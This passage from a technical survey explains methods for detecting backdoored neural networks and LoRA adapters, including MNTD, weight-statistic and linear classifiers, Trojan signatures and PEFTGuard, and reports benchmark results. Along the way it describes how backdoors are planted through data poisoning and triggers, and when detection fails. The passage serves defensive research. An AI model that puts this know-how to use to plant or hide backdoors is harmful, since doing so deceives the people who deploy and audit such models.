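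Ten queries can't contain all the thousands of different triggers in MNTD's 2,048 backdoored proxies, but they don't need to, because a query is useful whenever backdoored and clean models give different outputs on it, whatever it looks like. For example, Oh and colleagues made an image that digit classifiers tend to label "1" if they contain a max-pooling layer (one that shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small region) and "0" if they don't. The label was correct 94.8% of the time, even though a max-pooling layer has no appearance for the image to resemble.

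Learning a backdoor can also make a model respond oddly to inputs without the trigger. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, explain this through the network's last part, the head. In the simplest case, the head computes a score $z_i = w_i^{\top} h + b_i$ for each class, where $h$ is the list of features that the earlier layers extracted from the image. A triggered stop sign still has most of the features of a stop sign, so the target class $t$ needs a large advantage to outscore the stop sign class. Training can provide this advantage by increasing the size of $w_t$ or the value of $b_t$. Either change can also give class $t$ the highest score for many values of $h$ unrelated to the trigger.

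Yu and colleagues tested this by feeding random values of $h$ directly into the head and looking for a class with abnormally strong responses. Among more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean image classifiers, they flagged 99.03% of the backdoored models and 2.11% of the clean ones. Their method doesn't train a classifier on proxies, but it needs access to the head, which a cloud service would not normally give.

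Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect from the input side in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*. The attacker trained the model to put a whole unrelated kind of picture into one of its classes, without adding a pattern to the pictures. Many of the backdoored models also tended to put other unfamiliar pictures, which the attacker had never used, into that class.

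Kolouri and colleagues have a different intuition, that each litmus pattern becomes a collection of many triggers, so a network trained on any one of them is likely to respond. This may be partly true for small patches. Xu and colleagues found that their tuned MNIST queries emphasised local patterns, and suggested that this was because most of their proxies had small local triggers. But the random values of $h$ contain no trigger fragments, so detection can't require queries that resemble triggers.

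### How well MNTD detected the attacks it trained on

Xu and colleagues' main test covered five datasets. They used patches and faint blends as triggers on four of them, and inserted words on the film reviews, where only inserted words were possible. They trained 256 backdoored target models for each of the nine combinations of dataset and trigger, and 256 clean models for each dataset. The table gives the AUC. "Best adapted method" is the highest score among three detectors designed for other tasks.

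| Condition | MNTD | MNTD, clean proxies only | Neural Cleanse | Best adapted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 0.998 | 0.616 | 0.924 | 0.851 |
| MNIST, blend | >0.999 | ≤0.5 | 0.899 | 0.786 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.920 | 0.640 | 0.537 | 0.884 |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 0.955 | 0.738 | 0.572 | 0.815 |
| Voice commands, patch | 0.999 | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.898 |
| Voice commands, blend | 0.998 | 0.859 | 0.967 | 0.859 |
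| Electricity, patch | 0.981 | 0.944 | not applicable | 0.565 |
| Electricity, blend | >0.999 | >0.999 | not applicable | 0.935 |
| Film reviews, inserted words | 0.892 | ≤0.5 | not applicable | 0.957 |

MNTD's average is 0.971. Its weakest results were on film reviews and on CIFAR-10 patches.

Neural Cleanse is the only one of the four competing methods designed to judge a whole model. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign any input to that class, and it flags the model if one class needs a much smaller change than the others. It needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on the electricity and review classifiers. MNTD did better in all six remaining conditions. The gap was narrow for blended voice commands and very wide for CIFAR-10.

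The other three are Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, which look for poisoned examples in a training dataset, and STRIP, which checks inputs as they arrive. Xu and colleagues converted each method's results into a score for the whole model, in two cases by averaging over the training examples. They acknowledge that a direct comparison is unfair. These methods also had access to the target's training data, which MNTD does not use. Spectral Signatures did better than MNTD on film reviews.

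All of this dates from 2019, and the comparison says nothing about newer detectors. The basic result does hold up, however. When Yang and colleagues ran MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns again in 2025 on traffic-sign classifiers, the AUCs were between 0.92 and 0.98 for the simple architecture on which they had trained the detectors. (They then added alignment layers after the model's outputs to cope with other architectures.)

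*Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a later black-box detector that needs far fewer proxies. It shrinks pictures from an unrelated dataset, surrounds each with the same border of adjustable pixels, and tunes the border so that the model classifies these pictures as accurately as possible. The tuning works less well on backdoored models, apparently because the target class is adjacent to all the others and distorts how the model separates classes. The detector uses the model's outputs on some of the bordered pictures as features. With 20 proxies and one type of attack, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 1.0 for both patches and blends.

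They compare this with 0.92 and 0.955 for MNTD. Xu and colleagues obtained the same figures on their own networks, which were much less accurate, so the comparison is probably not like for like. The method also shifts work from the proxies to the target, because the defender has to tune a new border for every target. The target's gradients are unavailable, so this tuning is done by trial and error and takes many more than ten queries.

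### Training without backdoored examples

The version of MNTD trained on clean proxies alone shows how much the backdoored ones contribute. It uses a different objective:

$$\min_{X,\,\theta,\,\rho}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_2(\theta) + \frac{1}{\nu m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\; \rho - \mathrm{META}(\mathcal{R}_i(X);\theta)\big) - \rho.$$

A high score now means "normal", so the detector flags models that score low. The last term pushes the threshold $\rho$ up, and the middle term penalises every clean proxy whose score falls below it. The constant $\nu$ sets the balance between these two terms, and $\ell_2(\theta)$ discourages large parameters.

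This objective favours queries on which clean models are predictable, whether or not those queries reveal backdoors. On MNIST, the tuned queries looked somewhat like digits. A backdoored model is supposed to behave normally on digits, so it is not surprising that these queries did badly there. Backdoored proxies supply the missing information about which differences between models indicate a backdoor.

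That doesn't explain why the clean-only version worked so well on electricity records, or why it was no better than chance on reviews. The clean proxies may have been a poor standard of normality. They had learned from far less data than the targets, so a clean target could look as abnormal as a backdoored one. An AUC below 0.5 means that the clean targets tended to look more abnormal than the backdoored ones. Reversing the scores would fix that, but the defender would need labelled backdoored models to know to do so.

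Berta and colleagues obtained good results from clean reference models in a setting without this mismatch. In their scenario, a consumer-protection authority orders a model from a training service and supplies the data and training recipe, so it can train its own models the same way. It then measures how far the outputs of the service's model are from those of the clean reference models on a fixed set of inputs. The method uses backdoored models only to set the threshold for this distance. With 14 clean and 14 backdoored models and ordinary test images as inputs, it misclassified 2 of the 28 models on CIFAR-10 and 2 of 28 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With random noise as inputs, it misclassified 3 on CIFAR-10 and 7 on Imagenette.

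These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Berta and colleagues chose the distance measure after trying 100 combinations of settings on the same collections of models. But the chosen settings also worked on three other architectures, with no errors on two of them and two errors on the third. So a defender who can reproduce the target's training may need only a few backdoored models. MNTD's results are a better guide for someone who downloads a model from a stranger, because that person usually can't reproduce its training.

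### What a check costs

MNTD takes 2.6 milliseconds to check an MNIST classifier. As calculated earlier, its total time, including preparation, falls below that of Neural Cleanse after about 860 target models. For the adapted methods, that number ranges from 67 for STRIP, which took 738 seconds per model, to about 1,800 for Activation Clustering, which took 27 seconds.

The speed advantage over trigger inversion grows with the number of classes. Kolouri and colleagues compared their detector with a simplified Neural Cleanse that tries every pair of source and target classes. Testing all 90 pairs in a ten-class model took three or four minutes. Testing all 1,806 pairs in a 43-class traffic-sign model took about half an hour, while the litmus patterns took 20 milliseconds.

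Speed is now a weaker argument for proxies, because Yu and colleagues' method takes 12.7 milliseconds per model and needs none. Ignoring differences in hardware and in the models tested, MNTD would make up for its 14 hours of preparation only after checking about five million targets. For a downloaded model, whose head the defender can access, proxies are therefore worth training only if they improve detection. Yu and colleagues' method can't be used on a model behind a cloud service, where MNTD's ability to work with ten ordinary queries is still a major advantage.

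## Detectors that read the model's weights

A defender who has downloaded a model can compute features directly from its weights without any input data and without running the model, so the same procedure works on an image classifier, a malware detector or a game-playing agent. Weight analysis and trigger inversion were the two main approaches to detection in the TrojAI programme, and Reese and colleagues describe weight analysis as the faster one.

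### Why a backdoor may leave a trace

The clearest explanation concerns the final layer of an image classifier, which scores each class by multiplying its row of weights $w_i$ by the features $h$ from the earlier layers. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, start from the ordinary training update for a row:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[(y_i - \hat y_i)\, h\big].$$

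Here $\eta$ is the step size, $y_i$ is 1 if the training example has label $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_i$ is the probability the network gives class $i$. The difference $y_i - \hat y_i$ is positive only for examples labelled $i$, so a normal row adds multiples of the features of its own class and subtracts multiples of the features of all the others. Poisoned examples come from every class but carry the target label, so the target row also adds the features of stop signs, warning signs and every other class. In most image classifiers these features can't be negative, because they are the outputs of a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The average weight in the target row should therefore be unusually high.

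This argument doesn't extend to the earlier layers. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the average size of the weight tensors overlapped so much between clean and backdoored TrojAI image classifiers that a threshold on it did no better than guessing. This was despite the fact that a backdoored model has to react strongly to a small trigger, so its weights might be expected to be larger overall. But a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, classified 64% of held-out models correctly when given the size of every tensor separately. It was using a pattern across layers that nobody had predicted, and a defender needs labelled models to find a pattern like that.

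### From weights to features

The simplest features are summary statistics of each weight tensor. Consider two versions of a tiny layer that contain the same four numbers:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Feature | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest weight | 0 and 5 | 0 and 5 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 1.87 | 1.87 |
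| L1 norm (sum of absolute values) | 12 | 12 |
| Frobenius norm (square root of the sum of squares) | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Histogram (weights in 0–2, 2–4 and 4–6) | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Singular values | 6.71 and 2.24 | 6.85 and 1.75 |
| Nuclear norm (sum of singular values) | 8.94 | 8.60 |
| Condition number (largest singular value divided by smallest) | 3.00 | 3.91 |

The singular values of a matrix $A$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $A^\top A$. Here, $A^\top A$ has 25 on the diagonal and 20 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 45 and 5. The singular values describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions, which depends on how the weights are arranged as well as on their values. If a backdoor makes a layer respond strongly to one particular combination of inputs, the largest singular value may rise even though the histogram of weights hardly changes.

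A convolutional layer's weights form a four-dimensional array, so the defender must reshape them into a matrix before computing singular values. A layer with 64 output channels, 3 input channels and 3×3 filters can become a 64×27 matrix or a 192×9 one. This choice changes the singular values, though not the mean or the histogram, so the defender must reshape every model in the same way.

Reese and colleagues describe global features, which summarise a whole layer, and local features, which summarise each channel and can reveal changes that a layer-wide average would hide. With ten statistics for each of 60 tensors, every model becomes a row of 600 numbers. The defender then fits an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest or gradient-boosted trees, to the rows of the clean and backdoored proxies.

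### The linear method

Huster and colleagues use every weight as a feature instead of summarizing the weights. They ask whether a flat boundary in the space of all weights can separate clean models from backdoored ones. Their method has five steps.

1. Flatten. The defender groups the proxies by architecture and writes the weights of each one as a single long vector, always in the same order. Tensors whose size varies between models, such as the final layer when the number of classes differs, stay out. Each architecture gets its own detector.

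2. Normalise the weights and subtract a reference model. The defender divides each tensor by the standard deviation of its entries. If all the models started from the same public checkpoint, the defender also subtracts the checkpoint's weights.

3. Select tensors. The defender trains a separate logistic regression on each tensor, measures its AUC on held-out proxies over several random splits, and keeps the 25 tensors with the best averages. Without this step, a word-embedding table with 20 million entries could crowd out a normalisation layer with 64 entries that says more about the backdoor.

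4. Select weights. For each remaining weight $k$, the defender computes how well that weight alone ranks the proxies and keeps the 1,000 weights with the highest values of
$$\sigma_k = \big|\mathrm{AUC}_k - 0.5\big|.$$
A weight that tends to be higher in backdoored models ($\mathrm{AUC}_k = 0.8$) is as useful as one that tends to be lower ($\mathrm{AUC}_k = 0.2$).

5. Fit the classifier. If $z_i$ holds the 1,000 selected values for proxy $i$, its estimated probability of being backdoored is
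$$q_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u^\top z_i + c)}}.$$
The defender chooses the coefficients $u$ and the constant $c$ to minimise cross-entropy, with a penalty on large coefficients. To set the strength of the penalty, Huster and colleagues repeatedly held out a random 10% of the proxies, 30 times for each candidate value.

Subtracting a reference helps when combined with normalisation. On its own, it shifts every model by the same amount, so it can't make clean and backdoored models easier to separate. Suppose four weights are 0.50, −0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 in the checkpoint, and 0.52, −0.30, 0.16 and 0.12 after fine-tuning. The changes are 0.02, 0, −0.04 and 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.024. Dividing by this gives 0.82, 0, −1.63 and 0.82. The classifier then receives the pattern of the changes, regardless of how aggressive the fine-tuning was. On a TrojAI round of question-answering models,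 the AUC was 0.97 with subtraction and 0.90 without it. Leaving out the tensor selection instead lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.91.

Picking 1,000 weights out of millions can select weights that separate clean from backdoored proxies only by chance. If the pool holds ten million independent weights that have nothing to do with backdoors, and the defender has 25 clean and 25 backdoored proxies, each weight's AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{51/(12 \times 25 \times 25)} \approx 0.08$. The best 1,000 would then have AUCs of roughly 0.8 and above, or 0.2 and below, by luck. The defender therefore has to repeat both selection steps inside every training split, because selecting on all the proxies first would inflate the held-out AUC.

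The method needs a reasonable number of proxies, about 50 for each architecture according to Huster and colleagues. One early TrojAI round had 210 training models spread over nine combinations of task and architecture, or about 23 for each detector, and many of the nine detectors did poorly. When Huster and colleagues added models from the released test set to the training data, every detector reached an AUC of at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77.

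### Reordering the hidden units

The linear method assumes that weight number 5,000 plays the same role in every model. In networks trained from different random starts, it usually doesn't. Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each hidden unit separately. A permutation matrix $P$ reorders the hidden units if we replace $W_1$ with $PW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2P^\top$. The output stays the same:

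$$W_2P^\top\,\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) states the same property for networks with any number of layers.

For example, suppose one hidden unit has incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weight 5, and a second has incoming weights 3 and −1 and outgoing weight −2. For the input (1, 1), the units produce 3 and 2, and the output is $5 \times 3 - 2 \times 2 = 11$. Swapping the units leaves the output at 11 but changes the flattened weights from (1, 2, 3, −1, 5, −2) to (3, −1, 1, 2, −2, 5). A detector that treats a high first weight as suspicious would score these two identical functions differently. A layer with 64 units has about $10^{89}$ possible orderings, and training from a random start can end in any of them. The problem is much smaller for models fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint, because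 fine-tuning mostly preserves the checkpoint's order.

Huster and colleagues address this by sorting the entries of each tensor from smallest to largest. Position 5,000 then always holds the tensor's 5,000th smallest weight, whatever the order of the units. They tested this on fine-tuned TrojAI image classifiers and on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, whose organisers designed the backdoors to evade detection and trained every network from a random start.

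| Models | Starting point | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs, vision transformer | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI images, MobileNet | shared checkpoint | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI images, ResNet | shared checkpoint | 1.00 | 0.80 |
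| TrojAI images, vision transformer | shared checkpoint | 0.98 | 0.81 |

A plausible cause of the losses in the last two rows is that sorting discards where each change occurred, which is useful information when positions already correspond. Sorting also discards more than the order of the units. Matrices $A$ and $B$ above become identical after sorting, although no reordering of rows and columns turns one into the other.

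The rule of sorting after random starts but not after fine-tuning has exceptions. The unsorted detector was perfect on CIFAR-100 and reached 1.00 on a TrojAI round of reinforcement-learning agents, even though both had random starts. Position matters less if a backdoor pushes most of a tensor's weights in the same direction, which may have happened here. The losses from sorting are also inconsistent. On TrojAI's public leaderboard, the sorted and unsorted detectors both scored 0.99 on the same round of image classifiers for which the table shows large drops. The clearest loss on the leaderboard was on question-answering models, where sorting reduced the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81.

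Another approach is to build a detector whose output can't depend on the order. A team from SRI International, a research institute that took part in TrojAI, worked out what such a detector can compute. A general quadratic function of three weights has 13 coefficients. If its value must stay the same under every reordering, only four remain:

$$f(x) = \alpha + \beta S_1 + \gamma S_2 + \delta S_1^2.$$

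Here $S_1$ is the sum of the weights and $S_2$ is the sum of their squares, so the function uses the same information as their mean and standard deviation. The summary statistics from the start of this section are also permutation-invariant. Richer building blocks are available for a matrix whose rows and columns can both be permuted. One example is the product $XX^\top X$. Permuting the rows and columns of $X$ permutes those of the product in the same way. The SRI team stacked such operations into a neural network that learns invariant features.

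In practice, the learned features did no better than the simple ones. On TrojAI's first malware round, SRI's network had an AUC of 0.80 when given raw weights and 0.67 when given histograms. A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) reached 0.99 on that round with summary statistics and an ordinary classifier. Memory was also a problem, since ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights were too much for a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

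*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) tests newer invariant detectors. Each detector is a neural network trained on graphs that represent other models, with one node per neuron and one edge per weight. The order of the neurons has no effect because the nodes within a layer of the graph have no order. The paper's hierarchical version then merges each layer's neurons into a single node, so most of the processing compares whole layers.

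They trained 200 backdoored ResNet-18 image classifiers for each of three attacks: an opaque patch, a faint patch and a slight warping of the whole image. Each backdoored model had a clean twin trained with the same random seed and settings. The attacks altered and relabelled existing images instead of adding new ones, so the twins' training sets were also the same size. These precautions remove several of the accidental differences that a detector might exploit. The table gives the AUC for each attack.

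| Detector | Opaque patch | Faint patch | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Graph network, neurons only | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| Hierarchical graph network, best version | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Every detector was tested on the same attack it was trained on. The neuron-level graph network was still close to chance on two of the three attacks, while layer statistics were nearly perfect on all three. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suggest that simple statistics overfit less when there are few training models. The best hierarchical version improved on the statistics by at most 0.014, so a defender with a few hundred proxies should probably try the statistics first.

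### TrojAI scores by task

The TrojAI rounds cover a much wider range of tasks. The next table compares ICSI's weight statistics with the unsorted form of Huster and colleagues' linear method. The last column gives the best score Huster and colleagues found among the other teams. A dash means they or Reese and colleagues give no figure.

| Round and task | Weight statistics | Linear method | Best other team |
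|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

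Most of these scores are high, and the linear method used a single procedure to get its scores, while Huster and colleagues say the competing teams generally adapted theirs to each round. The method could also be fast. ICSI's detector checked all the models of the first malware round in about ten minutes, but the object-detection models of round 13 took 34 hours because the team extracted far more features from them and computed singular values for many tensors.

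The linear method failed most clearly in round 13, where Huster and colleagues tried seven configurations and none scored above 0.56. They attribute this to the training and test models coming from different distributions and having different triggers. The round 10 score, also for object detection, shows that the task itself was not the obstacle. A new trigger doesn't always defeat the linear method, since the sorted version worked well with changed triggers on small Fashion-MNIST classifiers. Only one team scored above 0.8 in round 13, and it used a form of trigger inversion, which searches each target model afresh and so relies less on the training models.

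In the third malware round, ICSI's detector had an AUC of 0.72, well above chance, but its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every model a probability of 0.5. It must have assigned very high probabilities to some wrong answers. Anyone who uses such a detector to reject models would first have to recalibrate its scores, which again requires labelled models similar to the targets.

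### Larger models

For one dataset and one type of trigger, Reese and colleagues found that detection by weight statistics became less accurate as the models grew. Their explanation is that a backdoor in a large network can be spread over many tiny changes, each within the normal variation of the weights, whereas a small network needs bigger changes to fewer weights. If this is right, the difficulty of detection depends on spare capacity, and a backdoor should be harder to detect in a large network with an easy task than in a network barely large enough for its task.

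Reese and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the trend. Larger models have more tensors and so yield more features, and a classifier with more features needs more proxies to avoid overfitting. The detector may therefore have become less accurate because it had too few training examples, even if the traces were just as strong. The models also differed in architecture, and backdoors may be easier to detect in designs such as ResNet than in others such as VGG. A cleaner experiment would widen a single architecture step by step while keeping the number of features constant, and check whether more proxies restore the accuracy.

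Other results are mixed on whether spare capacity hides a backdoor. In the early TrojAI round with few training models, Huster and colleagues' detector did better on question-answering models built on Electra and DistilBERT than on those built on the more complex RoBERTa. Their unsorted detector also had an AUC of 0.71 for ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 for the same architecture on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and leaves less capacity unused. But sorting raised the CIFAR-10 score to 1.00 too, so those models did contain a detectable trace. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues' ResNet-18 models have 11 million weights for ten classes of small photographs, yet layer statistics detected their backdoors almost perfectly. Spare capacity evidently doesn't hide a backdoor when the detector has enough proxies of the right kind, at least in models of this size. Large language models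 have thousands of times more weights, and training hundreds of them from scratch to test this isn't feasible.

### Looking for an outlier instead

Fields and colleagues use their observation about the target row without training a classifier. They call the raised average a Trojan signature and look for it with Dixon's Q test, an old statistical test for a single outlier in a small sample. The defender computes the average weight of each row in the final layer, sorts the $C$ averages so that $\bar w_{(1)} \le \dots \le \bar w_{(C)}$, and calculates

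$$Q = \frac{\bar w_{(C)} - \bar w_{(C-1)}}{\bar w_{(C)} - \bar w_{(1)}}.$$

Suppose the averages in an eight-class model are −0.04, −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01, 0.00, 0.01 and 0.07. The gap between the two highest is 0.06 and the full range is 0.11, so $Q = 0.55$. This exceeds 0.468, the published threshold for eight values at 90% confidence, so the test flags the model and identifies the last class as the likely target. The test uses no images or proxies and takes almost no computing time.

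On 174 backdoored and 502 clean TrojAI classifiers, the test missed 2% of the polygon backdoors and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean models at a threshold of 0.38. Backdoors triggered by photo filters were harder to detect. Fields and colleagues write that the test missed 2% of them with a 9% false-alarm rate, but their table of thresholds lists a 16.3% miss rate at that false-alarm rate. The test separated 40 backdoored traffic-sign classifiers from 20 clean ones without error.

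The traffic-sign models also provide evidence that the high average doesn't just reflect a larger class, even though poisoning adds examples to the target class. In this dataset, one class has 210 training images and another has 2,250. The target row stood out whichever of these two classes was the target, and no row stood out in the clean models.

The test fails when its assumptions don't hold. In an age classifier with a backdoor, the target row's average rose as expected, but it had started so low that it still didn't stand out. Comparing the model with a clean copy would have revealed the rise. The theory also assumes that the trigger works on inputs from every class, so a backdoor that affects only stop signs should raise the average less.

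Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the signature in nine backdoored language models that classify program code. They found no shift in the target row, even in models where they had trained only the final layer, so that the backdoor had to be there. They suggest this is because the models were larger than those in earlier tests and the triggers were subtler. Two other reasons seem likely. These classifiers have only two classes, so there is only one other row to compare the target row with, and $Q$ always equals 1. Many transformer classifiers also produce both negative and positive features, so a step in the original argument fails.

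The signature is unreliable in image classifiers too. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined a range of architectures and attacks and found that the target row's average was not always the highest. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, training instead raised the target class's bias, the constant that the layer adds to that class's score. In other models, the average looked normal but the row had an unusually long tail of negative weights. Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore combines several such indicators. It caught 97.17% of more than 5,000 backdoored models with 20 types of trigger and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models, taking about a millisecond per model.

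These detectors depend less on proxies than trained detectors do, but some still need other models for comparison. Fields and colleagues set their threshold of 0.38 by comparing the scores of labelled clean and backdoored models. Reese and colleagues recommend this method because the natural spread of the row averages varies with architecture and dataset. DFBScanner compares each target with a distribution of scores from clean models. For fine-tuned language models, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that needs other clean fine-tunes of the same base model but no backdoored ones. Clean models are easier to obtain than convincing imitations of an unknown attack, so an outlier test is the sensible first check for image classifiers with a single target class. An object detector or a game-playing agent may have no row of weights that corresponds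 to the attacker's goal, in which case the defender still needs proxies to learn where in the model to look.

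## Detectors for language-model adapters

To build a detector, it is feasible to train hundreds of adapters for a large language model, but not hundreds of such models from scratch. An adapter is a small file of weight changes that fits a public base model to a new task. The most common way to make one is LoRA, which leaves the base model's weights frozen. Users download adapters from hubs such as Hugging Face and load them into a base model they already have. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 10,000 adapters on Hugging Face in January 2024, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reported hundreds of thousands by May 2026.

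Adapters also make the detector's task easier. An adapter file contains only the changes made during fine-tuning, so the defender doesn't have to search for a backdoor among billions of weights from earlier training. As with other models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, positions in the matrices correspond from one adapter to the next.

### The update and its two factors

Take a weight matrix $W_0$ with $n$ rows and $m$ columns. LoRA replaces it with

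$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ is $n \times r$, $A$ is $r \times m$, and the rank $r$ is small. According to *Learning on LoRAs* (2024), a rank of 8 can be enough for a seven-billion-parameter model whose matrices are 4,096 by 4,096. Such a matrix has 16.8 million weights, while the two factors together have $(4{,}096 + 4{,}096) \times 8 = 65{,}536$, or 0.4% as many.

The factors are not unique. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $G$,

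$$(BG^{-1})(GA) = BA.$$

For example, these two pairs have the same product:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}6&0&0\\0&2&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two adapter files can therefore contain different numbers and still have the same effect on the model. *W2T* (2026) points out that this ambiguity is continuous, whereas the hidden units of an ordinary network can only be reordered. A detector that read $A$ and $B$ separately could give two such adapters different scores. The main detectors below avoid this by using the product of $A$ and $B$ or its singular values.

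### PADBench and PEFTGuard

Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, and trained a detector called PEFTGuard on it. The collection covers seven base models, five types of adapter and ranks from 8 to 2,048. To make each adapter, they took a random part of a text dataset, poisoned 5% of it or left it clean, and fine-tuned a base model on it.

They used four attacks on film reviews and news articles. InsertSent adds a fixed sentence about watching a 3D film with friends. RIPPLES adds one of five rare strings, such as "cf". Syntactic rewrites the text in a particular grammatical pattern, and StyleBkd rewrites it in biblical style. Each attack trains the model to label triggered reviews "positive" and triggered articles "World" news. They used two other datasets, Alpaca and Hard, to train models to follow instructions but give toxic answers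 when a trigger appears. The trigger is the word "SolidGoldMagikarp" in Alpaca and a sentence containing "Manchester United" in Hard.

PEFTGuard's input is the changes an adapter makes to a model's attention layers. Each attention layer has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output, and most PADBench adapters change only the query and value matrices. The defender multiplies out $BA$ for both matrices in every layer and stacks the results. Using the product gives adapters of different ranks the same shape and removes the ambiguity in the factors. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the input is a block of 64 × 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, more than a billion. A convolutional layer shrinks the block, and fully connected layers then classify the adapter as backdoored or clean.

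When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with one that averages neighbouring values, accuracy on an AG News test fell from 98% to 50%. With a layer that keeps the largest value in each region, accuracy was 89%. Averaging apparently removes the fine differences that help distinguish clean adapters from backdoored ones.

On attacks seen in training, accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% and the AUC between 0.984 and 1.000 across eleven combinations of dataset and attack on Llama-2-7B. Results were similar for the other six base models, for an image classifier and for a model that handles both images and text. On the Hard dataset, 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy, and 200 were enough for 100%.

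For comparison, Sun and colleagues tested MNTD, Xu and colleagues' query-based detector, on language models. It reached 88% accuracy on film-review adapters but only 51% on instruction-following ones, where PEFTGuard made no errors. Tuned queries evidently work much worse when a model writes free text than when it picks a class.

However, the test on seen attacks is easy because each PADBench condition uses one fixed attack. Most InsertSent adapters in the test set learned the same trigger sentence and target label as those in the training set, so they are near-copies.

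Some of the Hard adapters rarely give toxic answers even when triggered. Sun and colleagues kept them because an occasional toxic answer is still a risk. PEFTGuard classified all the Hard test adapters correctly, so it may have been responding to toxic text in the training data, whether or not the trigger worked. PADBench can't be used to check this because it has no adapters trained on toxic answers without a trigger.

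### Twenty numbers per adapter

A detector may need far fewer than a billion inputs. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) describe each adapter with 20 numbers and classify it by logistic regression. They expect a backdoor to be a simple link from a trigger to a response, and so to concentrate the adapter's weight update in a few directions.

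They compute five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in the 21st layer. The example matrix above, which has singular values $\sigma_1 = 6$ and $\sigma_2 = 2$, illustrates the calculation.

| Statistic | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | $\sigma_1$ | 6 |
| Frobenius norm | $\sqrt{6^2 + 2^2}$ | 6.32 |
| Concentration | $6/(6+2)$ | 0.75 |
| Entropy | $-0.75\ln 0.75 - 0.25\ln 0.25$ | 0.56 |
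| Kurtosis of the nine entries | fourth central moment divided by squared variance | 5.7 |

An update with the same Frobenius norm but two equal singular values would have a concentration of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. Kurtosis is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

For a real adapter, the defender can find the singular values without decomposing the large matrix. Writing $B = Q_BR_B$ and $A^\top = Q_AR_A$, where the columns of $Q_B$ and $Q_A$ are orthonormal, gives

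$$BA = Q_B\,(R_BR_A^\top)\,Q_A^\top.$$

The matrix in brackets has the same non-zero singular values as $BA$, but is only 16 by 16 for a rank-16 adapter. In the example, its diagonal entries are 6 and 2.

Next, the defender standardises each statistic. If the concentration for this matrix averages 0.60 over the training adapters, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then 0.75 becomes $(0.75 - 0.60)/0.05 = 3$. The defender then enters the 20 standardised values into the logistic regression.

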